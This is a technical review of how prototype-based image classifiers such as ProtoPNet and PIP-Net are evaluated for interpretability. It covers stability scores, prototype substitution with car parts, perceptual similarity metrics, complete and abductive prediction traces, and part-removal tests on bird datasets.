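These experiments rely on selected examples and don't give a score for each prototype. Huang and colleagues provided one, the stability score, alongside their consistency score. It uses the same box and the same annotated parts. For one prototype,

stability = (test photographs of its class with the same parts in the box before and after noise) / (all test photographs of its class)

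If noise leaves the list of parts unchanged in 18 of 30 photographs, the prototype's stability is 60 percent. The network's score is the average over all its prototypes. The noise is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A second version of the score uses noise chosen to do damage, and Huang and colleagues report that it leads to consistent conclusions. The table gives each design's lowest and highest scores with random noise across five backbones.

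| Model | Stability score, % |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 19.8–28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8–60.4 |
| ProtoPool | 55.3–62.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 53.5–64.7 |
| TesNet | 58.2–67.5 |
| Their own model | 63.5–72.1 |

In ProtoPNet, random noise changed the parts in the box about 40 to 46 percent of the time. Some of these changes are probably trivial, because the lists of parts before and after the noise must agree on all 15 parts. A box that shifts by a few pixels and loses the nape at its edge counts as unstable even if it is still on the head.

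A model can also be more consistent than another but less stable. With a DenseNet-121 backbone, 48.5 percent of ProtoPool's prototypes were consistent, compared with 24.9 percent of ProtoPNet's, but ProtoPool's stability was slightly lower (55.3 percent against 58.9).

A stable prototype can still be meaningless, because the stability score compares each photograph only with its own noisy copy. A prototype that matches a head in one photograph, a tail in the next and a twig in the third is perfectly stable if the noise leaves each match in place. A prototype that always peaks in the same corner of the image is also stable. Matches in the background pass especially easily, because a box that contains no annotated parts before or after the noise counts as unchanged, even if the match has moved from a branch to the sky.

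The score also doesn't measure how strong the match is. If compression traces raised a prototype's similarity without affecting its location, removing them could sharply reduce the similarity, but the prototype would still count as stable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists a measure that can detect this by tracking how much a prototype's rank among the other prototypes changes when the image is disturbed.

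### Classifying birds with pictures of cars

Instead of altering the photographs, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, altered the prototypes. They used the transformer-based ProtoViT and followed these steps:

1. Train the network on bird photographs in the usual way.
2. Run a collection of car photographs through it and find the car part that best matches each prototype.
3. Replace each prototype with the latent patches of that car part.
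4. Refit the final layer on the bird photographs.

They repeated the procedure with photographs of 13 bird species that don't appear in the bird dataset. The table gives accuracy on the usual bird test, averaged over five runs.

| Backbone | Original prototypes, % | Prototypes from other bird species, % | Prototypes from cars, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
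| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the best backbone, replacing every bird prototype with a car part lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The paper's most prominent example is a model that classified birds with 85 percent accuracy. Its most important reason for labelling one bird a least auklet was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes linked black wings with black car doors, and orange feathers with orange paint.

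Accuracy evidently can't show that a prototype's picture is a sensible explanation. The examples also give less reason to rely on visual plausibility, because people can easily think of a reason for these matches after seeing them. For instance, an eye and a headlight are both round and shiny. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to visual confirmation bias, the tendency to look for resemblances that support what one already expects. If people can find a reason why a bird matches a car, then finding a reason why it matches another bird is weak evidence that the network used that reason.

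The prototypes from unfamiliar birds are more troubling in practice. Anyone would notice a headlight in an explanation of a bird, but few would notice that a wing came from a species the network was never trained to recognise.

The experiment shows that a prototype's picture can be badly wrong without much loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that an ordinary ProtoViT's bird pictures are wrong. The backbone learned its features with bird prototypes in place, and the procedure then chose the closest car parts, so many of the new vectors may lie near the ones they replaced. In that case, the network still measures much the same bird features, and only the pictures attached to them have changed. Choosing close matches did make a difference, since accuracy was only 68.6 to 77.1 percent when Baniecki and Biecek simply used car photographs for the projection step during training. Refitting the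 final layer can also compensate for prototypes that no longer fit well.

A useful control would replace the prototypes with random vectors, since 2,000 similarity scores may describe an image well even if each prototype is arbitrary. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, tried something similar on handwritten digits, using a different kind of network in which each prototype represents a whole image and a decoder turns it into a picture. They fixed the prototypes at random values and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was comparable to that with learned prototypes, and the decoded pictures were still sharp, so a sharp picture in that network is not evidence that the prototype was learned.

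They also trained a network to separate zeros from all other digits, with 99.83 percent accuracy. One of its prototypes decoded to a clear zero, and the twelve test images nearest to it were all zeros. Yet the final layer assigned 66 percent of that prototype's normalised weight to the class of other digits. A viewer would have needed the weights as well as the images to discover that the prototype favoured that class.

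### Training on two views of the same patch

*PIP-Net* attributes the semantic gap to the way earlier models use class labels. Their training pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes, whether or not the images look alike. PIP-Net first teaches the network which patches belong together, and only then teaches it the classes.

The training software makes two altered versions of each photograph, and the designers choose alterations that a person would still consider similar. At every grid position, the network outputs one value for each prototype, and these values sum to 1. The alignment loss then compares the values from the two versions, z′ and z″, at the same position:

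alignment loss = −log(z′ · z″), averaged over all positions

The dot multiplies the two lists value by value and adds up the results. With only two prototypes, if both versions give (1, 0), the product is 1 and the loss is 0. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. Two identical but evenly split lists of (0.5, 0.5) still have a loss of 0.69, so the network also learns to assign each patch to a single prototype.

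The network could cheat by assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype. A second loss prevents this:

usage loss = −log(tanh(s)), averaged over all prototypes

Here s is the sum of a prototype's presence scores over a small batch of images, and tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. (The full formula adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) A prototype with a total of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, while one with a total of 3 has a loss of 0.005. Matches beyond that barely change the loss, so a prototype for something common, such as sky, can appear often.

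The network trains on these two losses alone for 10 passes through the data. It then trains for another 60 passes on both losses, using class labels as well.

This mainly addresses the right-to-left direction of Hoffmann and colleagues' condition, because it trains the network to treat patches as similar when people would see them as similar. It covers only the alterations that the designers included, so protecting against JPEG compression, for example, might require adding compressed images to the altered versions.

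The paper's clip-art scenes of suns and dogs show why the left-to-right direction is harder. If the network learns a separate prototype for each, suns go to prototype 1 and dogs go to prototype 2 in both versions of a scene, and the alignment loss is 0. But if suns and dogs both go to prototype 1, the alignment loss is still 0, because it never compares a sun with a dog. Prototype 2 can satisfy the usage loss by matching the grass. The class label is the same for both, so it doesn't help either.

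PIP-Net's losses therefore allow the problem in the example, where one prototype represents both suns and dogs. Their advantage is that they don't reward this merging in the first stage, so a backbone that already represents suns and dogs differently will probably keep them separate. In the second stage, however, PIP-Net favours explanations with few prototypes, which could encourage merging.

In measurements on real photographs, the ConvNeXt version of PIP-Net already had higher purity than the older models before it learned any class labels. With a ResNet backbone, purity at that stage was only 0.29, and it rose above ProtoPNet's 0.46 only after training with labels. Two-view training is evidently not enough by itself, and its success depends on the backbone. The comparison doesn't include a PIP-Net trained with labels but without the alignment loss, which would show how much that loss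 contributes.

There is some evidence that PIP-Net's prototypes don't match every kind of image. *PIP Net* describes a network trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, with thresholds set so that it accepted 95 percent of pet photographs as familiar. It accepted only 0.9 percent of car photographs and 12.9 percent of bird photographs. But Baniecki and Biecek's PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays accepted about 65 percent of bird photographs. Their car substitution doesn't work on PIP-Net, but only because PIP-Net has no projection step in which to swap the prototypes. They suggest that someone could design a similar manipulation for it.

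### Distances that stand in for human judgement

The most direct test is to ask people how similar the patches look, but this is slow and expensive. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) instead uses two automatic measures, LPIPS and DISTS. LPIPS runs two pictures through a trained image network and compares the resulting features, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. DISTS also compares features but measures structure and texture separately, so two patches of grass can count as similar even if the blades don't line up. For both measures, lower values mean greater similarity.

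Their model, EMN, explains a prediction by showing the three most relevant of 2,000 stored training photographs. Kim and Ha compared it with several part-prototype networks, including ProtoPFormer, another design based on transformers. On the bird photographs, the results for the top prototype were as follows:

| Model | LPIPS | DISTS | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.679 | 0.412 | 22.4 |
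| ProtoViT | 0.682 | 0.397 | 74.1 |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.677 | 0.372 | 50.5 |
| EMN | 0.644 | 0.355 | 68.7 |

EMN had the best values here and on four other image collections. It improved on ProtoPFormer by an average of 17 percent, but by only about 5 percent on the birds.

The ProtoPNet in this comparison classified only 22.4 percent of the birds correctly, far below the 75 to 80 percent that other researchers usually report, so it is a poor baseline. Even so, its LPIPS value was practically the same as that of ProtoViT, which was more than three times as accurate. LPIPS therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a prototype shows the features that distinguish one bird from another.

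A model can also improve its LPIPS score just by storing more pictures. When Kim and Ha increased the number of stored photographs from 200 to 5,000 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday images, LPIPS fell from 0.575 to 0.534 while accuracy barely changed. A larger stored set is more likely to contain a picture that resembles the test image, whether or not the resemblance has anything to do with the class.

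Another of their tests uses categories that people defined. They trained the models on 20 broad categories, such as trees, and hid the five narrower ones within each, such as pine and oak. They then checked how often the top prototype came from the same narrow category as the test image. The rate was 39.9 percent for EMN, 19.5 for ProtoPFormer, 15.9 for ProtoViT and 2.3 for ProtoPNet. Kim and Ha give the chance level as 1 percent, but a model that found the right broad category and then picked at random would reach 20 percent, which only EMN exceeded. The test gives better evidence of meaningful similarity than LPIPS does, but it concerns whole images and can't show whether two beaks look alike.

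Kim and Ha call LPIPS and DISTS "imperfect but scalable" and list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Both measures depend on features from a neural network, so they may share some of the errors they are supposed to detect in the classifier. They are probably most reliable for comparing a picture with a slightly altered copy, as in the JPEG experiment. If the two are almost identical by LPIPS but the prototype's similarity score drops sharply, the network has probably failed the right-to-left test. Comparing the heads of two birds in different poses is much harder, because a large distance may reflect the pose rather than the markings.

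Researchers could usefully compute these measures for thousands of matched crops and pick out the pairs on which the measures disagree most with the network's similarity scores. People could then judge those pairs, along with a random sample of the others to catch errors that the network and the measures share.

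## Tracing which prototypes produced a prediction

Galleries, part scores and similarity tests examine one prototype at a time, but the network makes a prediction by adding up points from all its prototypes. Explaining why a photograph got its label therefore requires listing every prototype's points, which published traces rarely do.

### Building a complete trace

For one photograph, a complete trace takes four steps:

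1. Run the photograph through the network and record each prototype's similarity score and the grid position where it occurred.
2. Crop the region at that position and place it beside the prototype's picture.
3. Multiply the similarity score by the prototype's weight for the class in question, which gives the row's points.
4. Add up the points and compare the result with the class total that the network produced.

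ProtoPNet's final layer has no constant term, so the two numbers in step 4 should agree except for rounding. If they don't, rows are missing.

The trace that Chen and colleagues printed for the red-bellied woodpecker fails this check because its three rows for that species add up to only 16.929 of the 32.736 points. The head (similarity score 6.499) and wing (similarity score 4.392) together contribute 12.619 points, less than the missing 15.807. The explanation "it has the head and wing of a red-bellied woodpecker" therefore covers less than two fifths of the total.

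Most of the missing points probably come from the species' seven other prototypes, at a little over 2 points each. But every prototype has a weight for every class, so the full sum also includes 1,990 rows for the prototypes of other species. Training pushes their weights towards zero, so a trace can usually leave them out, but they can still matter as a group. If their weights averaged −0.001 and their similarity scores averaged 1, they would subtract about 2 points, about as much as one of the missing rows adds.

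### What the exact sum proves

A complete trace shows how much each row contributed, but not what the row measured. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) points out that the contributions would add up exactly for any linear head, meaning any final layer that computes a weighted sum. Ordinary image classifiers usually have one too. Someone could attach an arbitrary picture to each feature of such a classifier, and the arithmetic in the trace would still be correct.

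In the networks that classified birds by their similarity to car parts, the class totals were still exact sums, and the row with the headlight did contribute its points. Recomputing the total can therefore reveal a missing row, but not a picture that misrepresents its prototype.

### Two penguins with the same top match

Since a full trace has thousands of rows, people shorten it, usually to the prototypes with the highest similarity scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show how this can mislead with an invented network that separates emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has only five prototypes and a 2 by 2 grid, so the whole trace fits in a small table. (The names of the prototypes are there to help the reader. Training doesn't produce them.)

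| Prototype | Similarity score | Emperor weight | Emperor points | Royal weight | Royal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | | | 47 | | 115 |

The network predicts "royal penguin". A trace with one row would show the royal beak prototype, with a similarity score of 8, as the reason for the prediction, and would imply that no other prototype scored higher.

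A second image has similarity scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. As in the first image, the royal beak is the strongest match, with the same score, and the royal total is 115. But the emperor total is now 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The one-row trace is the same for both images, so it can't explain why the network classified the first as a royal penguin.

Sorting the rows by similarity score also ranks the royal crests in the first image below the emperor's neck patch, even though the crests supply 30 of the royal penguin's 115 points and the patch supplies none. Sorting by points would avoid this.

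### Explanations that guarantee the class

Soria and colleagues propose listing enough matches to settle the prediction. An explanation is sufficient if every image that fits it gets the same class:

for every image x: if x fits the explanation, then class(x) = c

Here c is the class the network predicted for the original image. Logicians call this kind of explanation abductive, and the paper calls it an abductive latent explanation because it describes latent patches instead of pixels. It is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it would still guarantee c.

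The simpler of the paper's two search methods adds prototypes to a list in order of similarity score, highest first. After each addition, any unlisted prototype must score between 0 and the lowest score on the list. The method then tests whether each rival class could win, using the scores within those limits that most favor the rival. It gives an unlisted prototype the highest allowed score if its weight is larger for the rival, and the lowest if its weight is larger for the predicted class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the search stops.

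In the penguin example, the list begins with the royal beak at 8, so each of the other prototypes could score anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the first three prototypes score 8 and the crests score 0, which gives the emperor penguin 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and the royal penguin only 40 + 80 = 120. Adding the neck patch, at 3, limits the remaining prototypes to 3. The worst case is now 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 for the emperor penguin and 15 + 80 = 95 for the royal, so these two matches are enough to guarantee the royal penguin prediction.

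The explanation for the royal penguin prediction includes the neck patch, even though the patch is evidence for the emperor penguin. Its low score limits how many points the emperor penguin could have. Without such a limit, a list of royal penguin prototypes would not show how high the emperor penguin's total could be.

The other method uses geometry. Each explanation is a list of pairs, and each pair gives the similarity between one latent patch and one prototype. Suppose a patch lies at a distance of 0.2 from prototype A, and A lies at a distance of 1 from prototype B. The patch must then be between 0.8 and 1.2 from B, so in the original ProtoPNet its similarity to B must be between 0.53 and 0.94. Every pair on the list narrows the range of possible similarities between its patch and the other prototypes in this way. A refinement treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around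 a prototype, and encloses the intersection of two spheres in a smaller sphere. The search adds pairs until they guarantee the predicted class, then removes any that the guarantee doesn't need.

Both methods allow for every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce, so they may report more matches than real images require. The guarantee applies only to the scores. If the royal-beak prototype actually responds to snow, the explanation is still sufficient, but its description in words is wrong.

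### How many matches it takes

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes the simpler method needed.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Needed, correct predictions | Needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
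| Everyday objects, 10 classes | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Everyday objects, 100 classes | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The paper concludes that nearly all of these models' original ten-match explanations are misleading. Averages can't quite support "nearly all", because a few very long explanations can raise an average, and the average for correctly classified cars is only just above ten. For birds and flowers, though, ten matches fall so far short that the conclusion is probably right for most photographs.

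In every dataset where Soria and colleagues sampled wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones, perhaps because the winning class tends to have a smaller lead when the classifier is wrong. With the geometric method, correct bird predictions needed about 671 pairs on average, while wrong ones needed all 98,000. The researchers suggest treating a long explanation as a warning that the prediction is uncertain. They also admit that explanations with thousands of items are too long for people to use, which they regard as a finding about the networks.

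The result depends a good deal on the design. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other designs, including a "Gaussian" ProtoPNet whose prototypes are bell-shaped distributions instead of points. With the same simple search, these were the average numbers of prototypes needed:

| Model | Flowers | Cat and dog breeds | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
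| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |

(TesNet's figure for pets follows from its relative size, 4.4 percent of 370 prototypes.)

PIP-Net's 18 prototypes for birds is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to read such an explanation. The paper attributes this to PIP-Net's weights, which are never negative and are mostly zero. The predicted class's exact score can be calculated from only the prototypes with non-zero weights for that class. PIP-Net's similarity scores also can't exceed 1, so an unlisted prototype can't add more to a rival class's score than its weight for that class. A search based on these facts needed only 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets, but for birds it listed 28 percent of all the prototypes, far more than the simple search did.

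Individual photographs can differ greatly from these averages. For TesNet on birds, the standard deviation was 156 around an average of 58, so a minority of photographs must have needed hundreds. The average also depends on how the network was trained. Over all bird photographs, ProtoPNet's average was 239 in the 2025 experiments and 314 in the 2026 ones, although the two networks were almost equally accurate. Soria and colleagues didn't prune the networks for the 2026 comparison, and removing or merging redundant prototypes would shorten all the lists.

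### Matches that count against a class

A high similarity score counts against the predicted class when the prototype's weight for that class is negative, though people naturally read it as a reason for the class. Suppose a red-cockaded woodpecker prototype has a similarity score of 2.452 on the red-bellied woodpecker's photograph and a weight of −0.2 for the red-bellied class. The prototype then lowers the red-bellied total by 0.49 points. A trace that lists only the predicted class's own prototypes would omit this contribution.

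ProtoPNet's starting weight of −0.5 for other classes looks like a strong form of elimination, but at that stage it can't change which class wins. Let S be the sum of the similarity scores of a class's own prototypes, and T the sum over all prototypes. The class total is then

S − 0.5 · (T − S) = 1.5 · S − 0.5 · T

T is the same for every class, so the model predicts the class with the largest S, just as it would without negative weights. The negative weights only make the differences between class scores 50% larger, which increases the training loss for a mistake.

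Elimination can begin to affect the ranking when the last training stage makes the weights unequal. If a prototype's weight is −0.3 for one species and 0 for another, a strong match can move the prediction from the first species to the second. A trace should therefore show the sign of each weight and include any row with a large negative value.

Some later designs, including PIP-Net and the ProtoQuant model of Janusz and colleagues, don't allow negative weights, so a match can only add points to a class or leave its total unchanged. This makes a trace easier to read, although a match can still hurt the predicted class by adding points to a rival. It also makes it more awkward to use a feature as evidence against a class. If webbed feet rule out a woodpecker, the network has to add points to all the web-footed species instead of subtracting them from the woodpeckers.

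### Several rows for one reason

The three strongest matches for Chen and colleagues' Florida jay were all wing prototypes. They could have matched the same patch of blue feathers, so they may not be three separate reasons for the label. The number of rows in a trace means little by itself. If a network replaced one prototype of weight 3 with three identical copies of weight 1, every class total would stay the same, but the trace would have two more rows and the prediction would look better supported.

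Combining networks makes a prediction harder to trace. Chen and colleagues added the class totals of three ProtoPNets, which raised accuracy on cropped bird photographs to 84.8 percent. They describe the result as one larger scoring sheet that a person can read in the same way. But it has 30 prototypes per class instead of ten, and many probably repeat one another because the networks learned from the same photographs. Each network has its own feature space, so distances between prototypes from different networks won't reveal the repeats, but comparing where the prototypes match in a set of photographs would.

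Prototype collapse occurs when many of a class's prototypes become redundant. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Late in training, cross-entropy tends to pull the features of all images in a class towards their average, an effect known as neural collapse. Jia and colleagues argue that the latent patches converge too, and that the prototypes follow them until they all point the same way. Earlier models, such as TesNet, use a penalty to discourage this, but the classification loss can outweigh it.

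Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes or AMP, makes exact duplicates impossible. It keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles to one another, with length 1, after every training step. (The set of all such arrangements is called a Stiefel manifold.) The class total is

total = Σ σ · (largest value of (u · f)² over all latent patches f)

where the sum runs over the class's prototypes u, and σ is a weight that can't be negative. At each training step, AMP subtracts a small fixed amount from every σ and stops at zero, so prototypes that contribute little drop out completely. Each class starts with ten. Most bird photographs end up with about three active prototypes, and most car photographs with four.

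Two prototypes can have vectors at right angles and still respond to the same part of a bird, such as one to the colour of its head and the other to the head's shape. AMP therefore also penalises prototypes whose activation maps overlap, and rewards maps with a single concentrated peak.

When Jia and colleagues removed the right-angle constraint, accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 88.4 to 85.2 percent and the consistency score fell from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing only the overlap penalty lowered them slightly, to 88.1 percent and 74.6. The constraint clearly helps, but these figures don't show that it helps by preventing duplicates, because the consistency score can't detect them. Jia and colleagues didn't count duplicates in the older models or in AMP. The most direct evidence is a study in which 50 participants rated the parts highlighted by AMP as more distinct than those highlighted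 by ProtoPNet and TesNet.

The neural collapse explanation also seems too strong. If all the latent patches of a species converged on one vector, the network would represent a bird's head and wing identically. In the ProtoPNet that researchers examined in 2020, fewer than 2 percent of same-class prototype pairs were identical or very close. Partial convergence is more plausible, and it would still produce traces like the jay's.

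AMP's traces also need careful reading. The model illustrates each prototype with the patch that has the strongest response, but it doesn't replace the prototype with a training patch at the end, so the picture and the vector can differ. Because the formula squares u · f, two patches that lie in opposite directions along a prototype get the same score, and what they share may be hard to see.

### Predicting what happens when a part disappears

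If a trace attributes a large share of the points to the head, removing the head from the image should lower the class total. This tests both the row's label and its arithmetic, provided the expected drop is calculated first.

Removing a match usually lowers the class total by less than the row's full points. For example, suppose someone hides the part of the penguin image that matched the royal beak. That match supplied 80 points, but the same prototype has a similarity of 2 at another position. Max pooling now uses that value, so the row falls to 20 points and the royal total to 55. The emperor penguin's total is 47, so the classifier still predicts a royal penguin without its most important match. Calculating the fall requires the whole activation map of each prototype, since other rows may have matched the hidden region too. The calculation also assumes that hiding one patch doesn't change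 the features of the others, which may not hold in a deep network.

Covering a part of the bird in a photograph can itself disturb the network, as in the deletion tests. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Its dataset has 50 invented species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species combines parts chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The software can redraw any image without one of these parts, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so a missing beak is not unusual for the network.

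Their main test of correctness, single deletion, removes one part at a time and records how much the score of the right class changes. It then compares the order of these changes with the order of importance that the explanation gives, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of parts and d is the difference between a part's two ranks. Suppose an explanation ranks the parts as beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, while the measured order is wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. Four parts are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. FunnyBirds averages ρ over the test images and rescales it to between 0 and 1, so an explanation unrelated to the network would score 0.5.

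Other tests remove several parts together. One keeps only the parts identified as important in the explanation and checks that the prediction stays the same, which is an experimental counterpart to a sufficient explanation. Another removes only those parts and checks that the prediction changes.

Hesse and colleagues report that ProtoPNet did poorly on correctness and at highlighting different parts for different classes. They then looked at 1,000 of its matches and found that the patch in the test image touched the same part as the prototype's own patch in only 510. The test patch touched no part of the bird in 26.3 percent of matches, and contained four or five of the five parts in 18.5 percent. A patch that large shares a part with almost any prototype's patch, so some of the 510 agreements are weak evidence of a consistent meaning.

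The correlation in these tests compares only how the parts rank in importance, so a trace that overstated every effect tenfold could still get a perfect score. The tests also remove only one part at a time. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one changes little, and both seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. To include a prototype network, they also had to convert its matches into an importance score for each part, and they advise caution when comparing different kinds of explanation.

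*ConEx* (2026) uses the dataset to test heat maps built from named concepts, because redrawing a bird avoids the artificial look of masked pixels. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses it to find prototypes with mixed meanings and split them. It counts the different combinations of bird parts among a prototype's ten strongest patches and calls 1 divided by that number the pattern purity. Purity is 0.5 whether two combinations split the patches nine to one or five to five, so the method treats a prototype as inconsistent only if at least two combinations each appear in some minimum number of patches.

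### Removing parts from real photographs

Tomczyk and colleagues applied a similar test to 200 photographs from CUB-200-2011. They replaced the pixels of each part with the image's mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. They measured how well the claimed contributions predicted the effect of the replacement, and how much of a part's evidence remained afterwards. For example, if a part has 6 points of evidence before the replacement and 5 after, 83 percent remains.

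| Model | Rank correlation, claimed and actual effect | Evidence left after removal (mean colour), % |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.17 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.14 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 66.0 |
| SOP | 0.04 | 11.6 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 5.9 |

(PDiscoFormer divides every image into a fixed set of discovered parts, and SOP processes groups of features separately.)

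For ProtoPNet, the points credited to a part were almost useless for predicting the effect of removing it. All the networks in the table are vision transformers, which mix information from the whole image, so the figures may be less extreme for convolutional networks. The removed areas also look unnatural, unlike those in FunnyBirds, although using blur or noise instead led to similar conclusions.

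IsoPartFormer, the paper's own design, divides the bird into six parts and passes each through the transformer separately, so a part's points can depend only on that part's pixels. The class total is the sum of these points and a term for each pair of parts, which captures what the two show together. This gives IsoPartFormer an advantage in a test that removes parts, and its main version also has a far larger backbone than the ProtoPNet in the table.

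A comparison between two versions of the same design is more convincing. With the same frozen backbone and parts, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy only from 89.9 to 89.2 percent. Both versions produced exact sums, so the improvement came entirely from what the rows measured. Isolation isn't enough by itself, though. In SOP, little of the evidence survived removal, but the claimed contributions still failed to predict the effects.

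Tomczyk and colleagues also tried replacing one part of a bird with the same part from an image of another class, instead of removing it. Across the collections with closely related classes, the term for the replaced part then favoured the donor image's class in 57 to 80 percent of cases and the original class in at most 0.5 percent. The terms for the other parts hardly changed.

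## What happens when the model confuses similar classes

A complete trace shows how one class got its points, but the label depends on which class has the most points. When two species look alike, their traces can be almost identical, and the difference that decides the label may be too small to notice in either trace.

### A near-tie between two sparrows

Take an invented network that knows only the chipping sparrow and the field sparrow and has two prototypes for each. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, as in ProtoPNet at the start of training. For one photograph of a chipping sparrow, the full trace is:

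| Prototype | Similarity score | Chipping sparrow points | Field sparrow points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipping sparrow head | 3.9 | 3.90 | −1.95 |
| Chipping sparrow wing | 2.1 | 2.10 | −1.05 |
| Field sparrow head | 3.6 | −1.80 | 3.60 |
| Field sparrow wing | 2.2 | −1.10 | 2.20 |
| Total | | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The network correctly predicts a chipping sparrow, with a margin of 0.3. Each extra point of similarity to a field sparrow prototype adds 1 to the field sparrow's total and takes 0.5 from the chipping sparrow's, which narrows the margin by 1.5. The prediction therefore reverses if the field sparrow's two similarity scores rise by just over 0.2 in total. With scores of 3.7 and 2.35, for example, the field sparrow wins 3.05 to 2.975.

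A trace usually lists only the predicted class's prototypes. Before the change, it shows a chipping sparrow's head at 3.9 and wing at 2.1. Afterwards, it shows a field sparrow's head at 3.7 and wing at 2.35. The two explanations look equally convincing, and neither shows that the other species had almost the same scores. The class probabilities do show this. ProtoPNet calculates them by applying the softmax function to the totals, which gives 57 and 43 percent before the change.

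The change in the network's features needed to raise a score can be tiny, especially for a strong match. In the original ProtoPNet, the field sparrow's head score rises from 3.6 to 3.81 when the squared distance falls from 0.028 to 0.023. For the same gain at the wing, from 2.2 to 2.41, the squared distance must fall from 0.125 to 0.099, nearly five times as much.

Projection can also reverse a near-tie. The guarantee from Chen and colleagues covers only leads of at least 2Δ, where

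Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, which is between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always more than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must exceed 13.9 points. Even the red-bellied woodpecker's lead of 15.850 points is only slightly larger. The theorem describes the worst case, so many predictions with smaller leads probably stay the same when the prototypes move, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

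### The wing that a prototype has to ignore

Training is meant to prevent near-ties by making each prototype respond only to its own species, which is hard when two species share a part. In Huang and colleagues' example, a chipping sparrow prototype from a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone tends to match the wing, but it must not respond to the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow.

Chen and colleagues deliberately used the separation term and the cross-entropy to push each prototype towards features that only its own species has. This is sensible if the wings differ in some small way, but otherwise the wings have no such feature for the prototype to represent.

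Suppose a chipping sparrow prototype lies 0.1 from the chipping sparrow's wing patch in latent space, and that patch lies 0.1 from the field sparrow's wing patch. The prototype is then at most 0.2 from the field sparrow's wing patch. The original ProtoPNet would give it a similarity score of 4.61 for the chipping sparrow and at least 3.26 for the field sparrow. To lower the second score much further without losing the first, the backbone has to move the two wing patches apart. It might do this by representing a real difference between the wings. But a latent patch can depend on distant pixels, so the backbone might instead mix in information from the head or the background, and the viewer would still see a box around a wing.

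A prototype can also match the background instead of the bird. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the usual training pushes the prototypes of different classes as far apart as possible, which favours features that are easy to separate. For species that look alike, the easiest feature to separate may be the background. When the researchers trained a network of this kind on five species with similar features, some prototypes for the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross matched the surface of the sea.

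ST-ProtoPNet adds a second set of prototypes, and a new penalty pulls these towards the prototypes of other classes. A separation term still keeps each image's patches away from other classes' prototypes, and it is weighted six times as heavily as the one for the ordinary set. In the five-species test, the new prototypes matched only parts of the birds, such as heads and bellies. On all 200 species, across six backbones, a network with only the new prototypes was 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than one with only the ordinary ones. Prototypes of similar-looking species can evidently lie close together without reducing accuracy.

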